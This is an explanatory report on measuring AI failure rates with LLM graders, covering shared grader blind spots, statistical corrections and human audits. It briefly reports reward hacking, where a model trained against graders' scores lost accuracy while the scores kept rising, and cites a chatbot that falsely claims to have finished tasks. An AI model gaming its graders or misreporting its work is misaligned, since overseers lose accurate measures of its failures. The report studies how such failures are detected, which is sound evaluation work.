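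*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that graders' scores, and the disagreements between them, cannot reveal an error common to all the graders. If every grader passes a group of transcripts, the verdicts look the same whether the transcripts are acceptable or contain failures that all the graders miss. Distinguishing the two cases requires other information, such as human labels or a program that can check the answer.

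### Training against several graders

Researchers first studied this problem in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined several reward models by taking either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score resembles the any-flag rule, because one low score is enough to mark an answer down. When the researchers used either method to pick the best of many answers, quality did not start to fall as the number of answers grew. In reinforcement learning, preventing that fall also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers used another reward model as the measure of true quality, so the experiment could not reveal errors that this model shared with the ensemble.

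*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) confirmed that ensembles of reward models help, but found that training still exploited errors that every member shared. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. Later methods, which *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys, reduce the computation that ensembles need, for example by giving one network several scoring outputs or by averaging the parameters of several models. Members that share most of a network may also share more errors.

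More recent experiments show the same limit when the graders are language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems was rewarded with the average score of four graders, including itself. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the graders' average score kept rising.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, one of the models refused to answer 98% of such questions that it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. A majority vote of five graders barely helped, and the two models still refused 85% and 95% of these questions. The graders tended to reject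 the same correct answers. Of those that one grader rejected, 76% to 88% were also rejected by at least two of three others.

These were wrong rejections, or false alarms. Yue and Vance found that wrong answers accepted by a lenient grader mostly did not carry over to new questions. But those errors concerned single answers, and the experiment did not test a grader that consistently accepts one recognizable kind of failure.

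### Estimating the failures that no grader found

Two graders' results can also be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method for fish in 1896, Lincoln devised it independently for waterfowl in 1930, and it applies to any search by two people or agents.

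Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes a version by the mathematician George Pólya. One proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same. If the two work independently, the second should find the same share of the first's errors as of all *e* errors in the text. So *c*/*a* = *b*/*e*, which gives

*e* = *a*·*b* / *c*.

Suppose one grader finds 60 of model B's 120 failures, a second finds 50, and both find 40 of the same ones. Together they have found 70 different failures. The formula estimates a total of 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which implies that the graders missed only five failures, when they actually missed 50.

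The estimate is too low because failures that are hard for one grader to catch are also hard for the other. Suppose both graders can detect 75 of B's failures, and neither can detect another 45. The first grader catches 80% of the detectable failures (60), and the second catches two thirds (50). If they miss detectable failures independently, 40 failures are caught by both. The formula then gives an estimate of 75, which is correct for the detectable failures but leaves out the other 45.

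The error can leave the wrong model ranked first. If the graders found 72 and 70 of C's 80 failures, with 63 in common, the formula would give the correct total of 80. The company would still choose B, because its estimate is 75.

If the two graders specialize in different kinds of failure, their overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. For example, if they found 60 and 50 failures but only 15 in common, the estimate would be 200. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two graders seldom raise the same ones, so people should remove them before applying the formula.

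The method works well if the second search is random, as when people read a random sample of all B's transcripts, flagged and unflagged. If they recognize every failure in the sample, the share of those failures that the grader also flagged is an unbiased estimate of its recall. But this again requires people to read transcripts.

### Checking the winner with a held-out grader

A held-out grader can reveal when a candidate won because the first grader's errors lowered its failure count. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a model to score well on one reward model raised its score on that reward model but not on another trained on the same data.

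The check helps less if the two graders have low recall on the same candidates. In the earlier model with 16 candidates, the winner's true failure rate is 27% below the typical rate, but the first grader shows a reduction of 59%. Suppose a second grader's recall varies between candidates by the same amount. If the two graders' recalls are unrelated, the second grader shows the correct reduction of 27% on average. If the logarithms of the two recalls have a correlation of 0.5, it shows about 45%, and if the correlation is 1, it shows 59% again. To calculate a reduction, the company needs the second grader's counts for some of the other candidates as well as the winner.

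A grader from another company may not be independent enough, because frontier models share many errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a held-out grader. For the chatbot that falsely claims to have finished tasks, a program could compare each claim with the company's own records. The program might miss some failures, but probably not because the chatbot worded its claims convincingly.

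People can also settle the cases on which two graders disagree. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, a second grader judged 3,000 responses without seeing the first grader's verdicts. An author then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements. The sample of agreements is needed to find errors that both graders made. For rare failures, though, the company would need a much larger sample of agreements.

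A held-out grader becomes less independent of the choice each time a company acts on its verdict. Suppose the grader wrongly approves a bad candidate 10% of the time. If the company sends it ten bad candidates in turn and ships the first one it approves, the company has a 65% chance of shipping a bad candidate, assuming the grader's errors are independent. If the company also revises its prompts after reading the grader's explanations, the prompts can adapt to that grader as they did to the first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes that repeated optimization against one panel of graders can expose the blind spots its members share.

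Afrin and Shihab give a mathematical form of this limit. Their bound on how much a panel overrates the best of *K* candidates, on average, is √(2·*v*·log *K*), where *v* describes how widely the panel's errors vary between candidates. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the bound by only 41%. But when earlier scores guide the search, the bound holds only if the panel's errors on each new candidate are still centred on zero and vary no more widely than before. This condition fails once the scores have steered the search towards failures the graders overlook.

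A company can keep a held-out grader useful for longer by using it only on finalists and telling the people or agents who revise the candidates only whether each one passed. To test whether the grader still works, the company can have people label failures from candidates before and after a round of revision, then compare the grader's recall on the two sets. If recall has fallen, the revisions have produced failures that this grader also misses, and the company needs a different check.

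## Correcting the counts and choosing among finalists

A company that knows how often its grader makes each kind of error can work back from the flagged rate to the true failure rate. The flagged rate *q*, true failure rate *p*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* satisfy *q* = *r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the chatbot's third prompt, a grader with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.02% flagged 80 per 100,000 transcripts. The formula gives 0.0006/0.5998, or 100 failures per 100,000, which is the true rate.

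The company has to estimate *r* and *f* from a calibration set, and when failures are rare, a tiny error in *f* can change the corrected rate substantially. If the company put *f* at 0.04% instead of 0.02%, the corrected rate would fall from 100 to 67 per 100,000. With *f* at 0.1%, the corrected rate would be negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the typical error of the estimate that covers noise in both the flag count and the calibration set. (Their "positive" is a correct answer, so their specificity is recall here.) Its square is about

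[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*_a + *p*²·*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*_f] / (*r* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of graded transcripts, and *n*_a and *n*_f are the numbers of acceptable transcripts and failures in the calibration set. With 1,000 acceptable transcripts, the middle term alone produces a typical error of about 75 failures per 100,000, for a prompt that has 100. The company can avoid this error by reading the flagged transcripts and discarding the false alarms. The correction is then simply *p* = *q*/*r*, the confirmed failures divided by recall.

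### Why a shared correction never changes the order

If the company uses the same *r* and *f* for every candidate, the corrected difference between two of them is

(*q*_A − *q*_B) / (*r* − *f*).

The denominator is positive for any grader better than chance, so the candidate with the lowest flagged rate still has the lowest corrected rate. In the four-model example, the grader caught 293 of 390 failures, a pooled recall of 75%. The table shows each model's corrected number of failures, calculated with the pooled recall and with the model's own recall.

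| Candidate | Confirmed flags | Corrected with pooled recall | Corrected with own recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 106 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| C | 72 | 96 | 80 |
| D | 81 | 108 | 90 |

The pooled correction gets the total number of failures right but widens B's apparent lead over C from 12 failures to 16. The choice reverses only when each model's count is corrected with the grader's recall on that model's failures.

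Estimating recall for each candidate is expensive, so some researchers try to predict it. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a method for ranking a new model that has no human labels. The method uses older models to learn how each judge's preferences differ from people's depending on a response's length, formatting and content. The correction can therefore differ between candidates, but it would miss a new kind of failure that these features don't reflect.

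Dividing a candidate's count by its own recall doesn't correct the count if the grader flags nothing, because zero divided by any recall is zero. The ordering agent's gate, for example, passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true failure rate. A company that picks the candidate with the lowest count is especially likely to have this problem, and it can then learn the failure rate only from human labels.

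When a grader with low recall flags some conversations, the correction to its count is large and depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a grader flags 10% of conversations and has a recall of 20%, the true failure rate is 50% if there are no false alarms, but 33% if the grader flags 5% of acceptable conversations.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adjusts the grader's average using human labels on the same candidate's transcripts. Suppose a grader flags 20% of 10,000 transcripts. People label a random 500 of them and find 150 failures, or 30%. The grader flagged 110 of the same 500, or 22%. On this sample the grader's rate was eight points too low, so the company adds eight points to the 20% and estimates a failure rate of 28%.

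A refinement called PPI++ also chooses how much weight, λ, to give the grader:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all transcripts − grader's rate in the sample).

With λ = 1, the estimate is 30% + (20% − 22%) = 28%, the same as plain PPI. With λ = 0, the grader's verdicts have no effect and the estimate is 30%. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest chance error. The formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that the best λ for yes-or-no verdicts is roughly precision minus elusion (the share of unflagged transcripts that are failures), provided the company has graded far more transcripts than it has labelled. If 99 of the 110 flagged transcripts in the sample are failures, precision is 90%. The other 51 failures are among 390 unflagged transcripts, so elusion is 13%. This makes λ about 0.77 and the estimate 28.5%.

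The company would get the same 28.5% by multiplying the flagged share by precision and the unflagged share by elusion, then adding the results (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.131). So a company that confirms its flags and audits a random sample of unflagged transcripts is using a form of PPI++. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no standard estimator has a smaller chance error with the same randomly chosen labels.

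*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI for an average is algebraically the same as a method that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to their later regression estimator. PPI assumes nothing about the grader's quality, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, but the labelled transcripts must be representative of the ones being estimated. Failures that the grader misses therefore don't bias the result if the people labelling transcripts can see them, although they do increase the number of labels needed.

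### How many labels each method needs

For rare failures and a grader without false alarms, Chen and colleagues' formulas simplify a lot. If people label *n* random transcripts from one candidate, and the grader has read many more, the squared typical error of the estimated failure rate is about

- *p*/*n* for human labels alone,
- *p*(1 − *r*)/*n* for PPI or PPI++,
- *p*(1 − *r*)/(*r*·*n*) for Rogan-Gladen, with recall estimated from the same labels.

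PPI needs a tenth as many labels as human review alone for model C, where the grader's recall is 90%, and half as many for model B, where it is 50%. PPI therefore saves the fewest labels on the candidates whose failures the grader misses most. Rogan-Gladen saves none at a recall of 50%, and below that it does worse than human review alone, because it uses the labelled sample only to see what share of the failures the grader flagged and ignores how many failures the sample contained.

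Chen and colleagues compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each and treated a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The 90% confidence intervals for one model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals ruled out little of the possible range from 0 to 1. With the judges' raw verdicts, the intervals for some pairs never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. All the rates in these tests, including the simulations, were between 10% and 90%, so the tests do not show how the methods behave when failures are rare.

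Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when the calibration set and the candidate's transcripts contain different shares of failures, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. A company could therefore calibrate it with planted failures, which are much easier to obtain than naturally occurring ones. PPI++, by contrast, needs new labels for every candidate.

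Very small calibration sets cause trouble for all of these methods. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that PPI++ can be less accurate than human labels alone when labels are scarce, because the estimate of λ is noisy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that, for normally distributed scores with 50 labels and a very large unlabelled set, one version of PPI++ helps only when the correlation between grader and human scores exceeds about 0.14. This threshold is low, but scores are far from normally distributed when failures are rare, and 50 random labels would usually include no failures.

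In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by fitting the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range suggested by the calibration set. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they fitted transcripts separately according to the judge's confidence. The method can't make up for a lack of failures in the calibration set. If there are none, the fit allows any recall from 12.5% to 87.5%.

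### A correction that confidently favoured the wrong model

Fiedler tested these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The candidates were two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge saw a question and a model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Fiedler calls a correct answer a "positive", but in this report a wrong answer is a failure.

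Fiedler proposes checking two quantities before trusting a correction. The first, *J*, which medical researchers call Youden's index, equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. The second, Δ*J*, is the difference in *J* between the two candidates. If it is far from zero, the company should not use the same error rates for both.

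Gemma answered 23.4% of the biology questions incorrectly and Qwen 28.2%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 percentage points. Both checks gave a clear warning. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and Δ*J* was −0.29 (95% interval −0.46 to −0.13). With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the values were 0.18, 0.53 and −0.35.

The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A negative number means Gemma appeared to fail more often. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. The last two rows use separate labels for each model.

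| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
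| Separate Rogan-Gladen | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
| PPI++ | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) |

In biology, the wrong model was already ahead on the raw verdicts, and the shared correction more than doubled the error with Mistral Large. As with the four models, the correction divides the raw difference by *J*, so the difference keeps its wrong sign and grows (−12.7/0.38 is about −33).

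The cause was mainly false alarms, not misses. Mistral Large caught 35% of Gemma's wrong answers and 40% of Qwen's, a difference that chance could explain. But it rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the figures were 25% and 3%. Some of these rejections may have been right about the reasoning. The prompt told the judge to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but the answer key covered only the final choice, so rejecting a correct answer for its weak explanation would count as a false alarm.

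If a company measures error rates on model B and applies them to model A, the estimate of A's failure rate is off by

[*p*_A·(*r*_A − *r*_B) + (1 − *p*_A)·(*f*_A − *f*_B)] / (*r*_B − *f*_B).

When failures are rare, 1 − *p*_A is nearly 1, so even a small difference in false-alarm rates can dominate the estimate unless people remove the false alarms. Once they do, *J* equals recall and Δ*J* is the difference in recall.

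On the mathematics questions, the intervals for Δ*J* included zero for both judges, so the shared correction appeared defensible. But the corrected results showed a clear lead for Qwen even though the two models were practically equal. An interval may include zero only because the calibration set was too small to reveal a difference.

PPI++ was the best method overall. It showed no clear difference in mathematics and the right direction in biology, but it overstated Gemma's lead in biology nearly threefold. All the biology estimates relied on the same 239 calibration questions, so an unlucky split may partly explain this. With half as many labels, PPI++ gave similar estimates and wider intervals. Across both label budgets, only one of its four biology intervals contained the true lead.

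Fiedler also tested questions about law and engineering. In each subject, one judge's raw verdicts came close to the true difference, but only because its errors on the two models happened to cancel.

### Testing whether a correction carries over

Before reusing a correction, a company can check it on a few trusted labels from each new candidate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calls this a transport test. Landesberg and Narayan use trusted labels from one candidate to learn how to convert a cheap judge's scores into trusted scores. For every other candidate, they recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted labels and testing whether the converted scores match the trusted scores on average. If they don't, the company should recalibrate for that candidate or decline to state its level of quality.

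A test of this method compared five versions of an assistant on 4,961 prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and the trusted labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the test could not reveal errors that the two models shared. The conversion learned on a Llama model also worked for a rerun of the same model, a version with a different system prompt and a larger Llama model. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, overrating it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though that version was so poor that it still ranked last. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini's scores for its own code also failed.

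The test works for average quality, where every label carries some information, but it has little power for rare failures. If the company labelled 200 random transcripts from model B, there would be an 89% chance that the sample included none of the grader's 60 misses, and B would then pass with an average error of zero. Misses and false alarms can also cancel out in the average. For rare failures, passing the test is weak evidence unless the sample contains a reasonable number of failures.

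On human preferences, Landesberg and Narayan's conversion gave intervals about a ninth as wide as Rogan-Gladen's. The conversion keeps the judge's full score, whereas Rogan-Gladen reduces it to yes or no. But when they changed the share of positive cases in the calibration set from about 50% to 30% or 70%, the conversion was off by 0.14, while Rogan-Gladen's error stayed below 0.01. A company that deliberately fills its calibration set with failures would have this problem with the conversion.

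### A procedure for choosing among finalists

A company can combine these methods by using the grader to eliminate some candidates and people to choose among the rest. It first grades every candidate on the same conversations and has staff confirm the flags. A candidate's confirmed failures are a lower limit on its total, so the company can safely drop a candidate with 300 confirmed failures once it has good evidence that another has fewer than 300 in all. It should not drop a candidate merely because its count is slightly above the lowest. In the four-model example, the best model, C, has 20% more flags than B.

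Suppose the company audits two finalists, B and C. Staff read the same number of randomly chosen unflagged transcripts from each, in one shuffled pile, without knowing which model wrote which. They spend about the same time on each transcript. If they searched harder through the favourite's transcripts, they would find more of the failures the grader missed and make the favourite look worse than a rival with the same failure rate.

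The company should also fix the number of readings in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods assume earlier labels do not influence which items people label next. If staff stopped as soon as the preferred model was ahead, the usual intervals would be too optimistic.

If staff read 5,000 unflagged transcripts from each model, each miss they find represents about 20 misses among all of that model's unflagged transcripts. They would find three of B's misses on average and most likely none of C's, which gives this result.

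| Finalist | Confirmed flags | Misses found in 5,000 | Estimated failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 3 | 120 | 72 to 235 |
| C | 72 | 0 | 72 | 72 to 146 |

The company would now correctly choose C, but the intervals overlap widely. Allowing for chance in the audit, the corrected estimates favour C about 88% of the time. With only 1,000 readings from each model, that would fall to 43%, because more than half of such audits would find none of B's misses.

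Finally, the company runs the chosen model on new conversations, has the grader flag failures, and audits a new random sample of the unflagged transcripts. The new human labels matter as much as the new conversations, because dividing the new flag count by the old estimate of recall would carry over any luck in the first audit. A direct comparison also requires new measurements of the runner-up, because a model that lost partly through bad luck looks worse than it is.

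### How calibration noise brings back the optimizer's curse

A corrected estimate can be right on average for each candidate and still be too low for the winner. Suppose four models each have 120 failures, of which the grader flags 60, and staff read 5,000 unflagged transcripts from each model. The number of missed failures they find varies by chance, and the company picks the model with the fewest. The lowest of the four estimates averages about 87, so the company would underestimate the winner's failures by 27%. It would also estimate the grader's recall on that model at about 69%, when it is 50%. Counting every failure perfectly would leave a much smaller error, with the lowest of the four counts averaging about 109.

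The correction removes the grader's bias but adds noise, because a handful of misses stand for a large number. Hu and Tang give a formula for the result. If the true failure counts have a standard deviation of σ_t and the estimates have a chance error of σ_e, the winner's estimate is too good by an average of

*k*·σ_e² / √(σ_t² + σ_e²),

where *k* depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for four. With σ_t = 17 and σ_e = 35, which are realistic for this example, the winner would appear to have about 40 fewer failures than the average candidate but would really have only eight fewer.

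The curse also affects a company that tests a single new version and adopts it only if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes the product worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The company would wrongly adopt the change 16% of the time, and in those cases the test would overstate the change's value by an average of 1.5 standard deviations.

Selection can also inflate published scores when no AI grader is involved. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that it inflated a top leaderboard score by 0.9 percentage points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that when 11 open models were tuned in several ways, the winning configurations' reported scores were consistently too high.

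The correction in *SOTA or Luck?* uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and ranks the models again each time. A company could do this with its human labels to see how often each finalist comes first. But a bootstrap can only reuse failures that somebody found. If the audit of C found no misses, every new sample would also contain none, and C's estimate would look far more certain than it is.

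Wider intervals are safer. The simplest method that Zrnic and Fithian discuss divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the candidates. With four candidates, each gets a 98.75% interval, and the winner's interval is valid whichever candidate wins. For a model with no misses in 5,000 readings, this raises the upper limit from 74 misses to about 102. Zrnic and Fithian's own method gives narrower intervals than this when the winner is far ahead of the rest.

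### When the labels cannot separate the finalists

Suppose two finalists each have about *N* unflagged transcripts, staff read *n* from each, and the finalists have *M*_B and *M*_C misses. The typical error in the estimated difference is about √(*N*·(*M*_B + *M*_C)/*n*). If staff read 5,000 transcripts each from B and C, this error is 37 failures, almost as large as the true difference of 40. To separate the two models on these conversations by the usual statistical standards, staff would have to read roughly 30,000 transcripts from each, which would take about 1,000 hours in total at one minute per transcript.

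A good way of finding suspicious transcripts can reduce the amount of reading needed. In the earlier example, staff read B's 2,000 most suspicious transcripts and found that it had at least 110 failures. Suppose they did the same for C and found seven misses, bringing its total to 79 failures. They would then need to show that C had fewer than 31 further misses. This would take about 9,500 readings chosen at random from C's other transcripts, if they found no misses among them. Reading more of C's transcripts than B's is fair at this stage, because it can only add to C's count.

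If the company can't do even that, it should treat the finalists as tied on this kind of failure and choose between them for another reason, such as cost or how serious the confirmed failures are. Or it could choose the finalist whose range has the lower upper limit. In the table, that is C, whose upper limit is 146 failures, compared with 235 for B. In either case, it should report the range for the model it ships, not the single estimate that happened to be lowest.
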